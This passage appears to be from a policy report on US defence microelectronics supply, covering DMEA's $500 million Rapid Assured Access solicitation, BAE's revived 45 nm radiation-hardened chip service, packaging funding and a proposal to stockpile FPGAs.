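The Defense Microelectronics Activity, the Pentagon agency that runs the Trusted Foundry programme, is trying to add suppliers. *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency invited American foundries to bid for long-term contracts, with offers due on 27 July. Bidders must already have production-qualified factories in the continental United States and must offer design help and packaging. They must also let several customers share one wafer, which spreads the cost of masks and suits small military orders.

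The contracts have pre-agreed terms, so a weapons maker can place an order without months of negotiation. Orders to all the winners combined can reach $500 million, but that total isn't guaranteed. The contracts would give the Pentagon alternatives if one supplier left, as IBM did, but they wouldn't by themselves pay a foundry to keep an unprofitable process running.

In July the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced $16 million for BAE Systems to re-establish its service for radiation-hardened chips made on an older 45 nm process. Customers will be able to order standard parts or develop their own with BAE's help. The main benefit is that existing missile and space programmes won't have to redesign and requalify their electronics. The money seems well spent if it avoids even a few such redesigns, though the announcement gives no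 estimate of the savings.

BAE has also worked on a replacement. The company says the Pentagon awarded it $60 million in 2022 to help bring radiation-hardened designs to Intel's newer processes. The 45 nm service can support existing weapons while engineers develop and test the newer chips.

Packaging has received less money than fabrication, although nearly all packaging is done abroad. Advanced packaging had the smallest share of the budget in CSIS's breakdown of the Pentagon's main chip programme, but that work produced prototypes with Intel and the American radio-chip maker Qorvo. Microsoft's recent decision to use Intel's packaging for some of its chips may help more, because a steady commercial customer can keep a packaging line busy between military orders.

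The Atlantic Council also recommends stockpiling critical FPGAs. They suit storage better than most chips because they stay useful for decades and a contractor can program the same blank part for a radar or a missile. The Pentagon would first have to find out which FPGAs its weapons contain, and its suppliers are still not required to disclose this.
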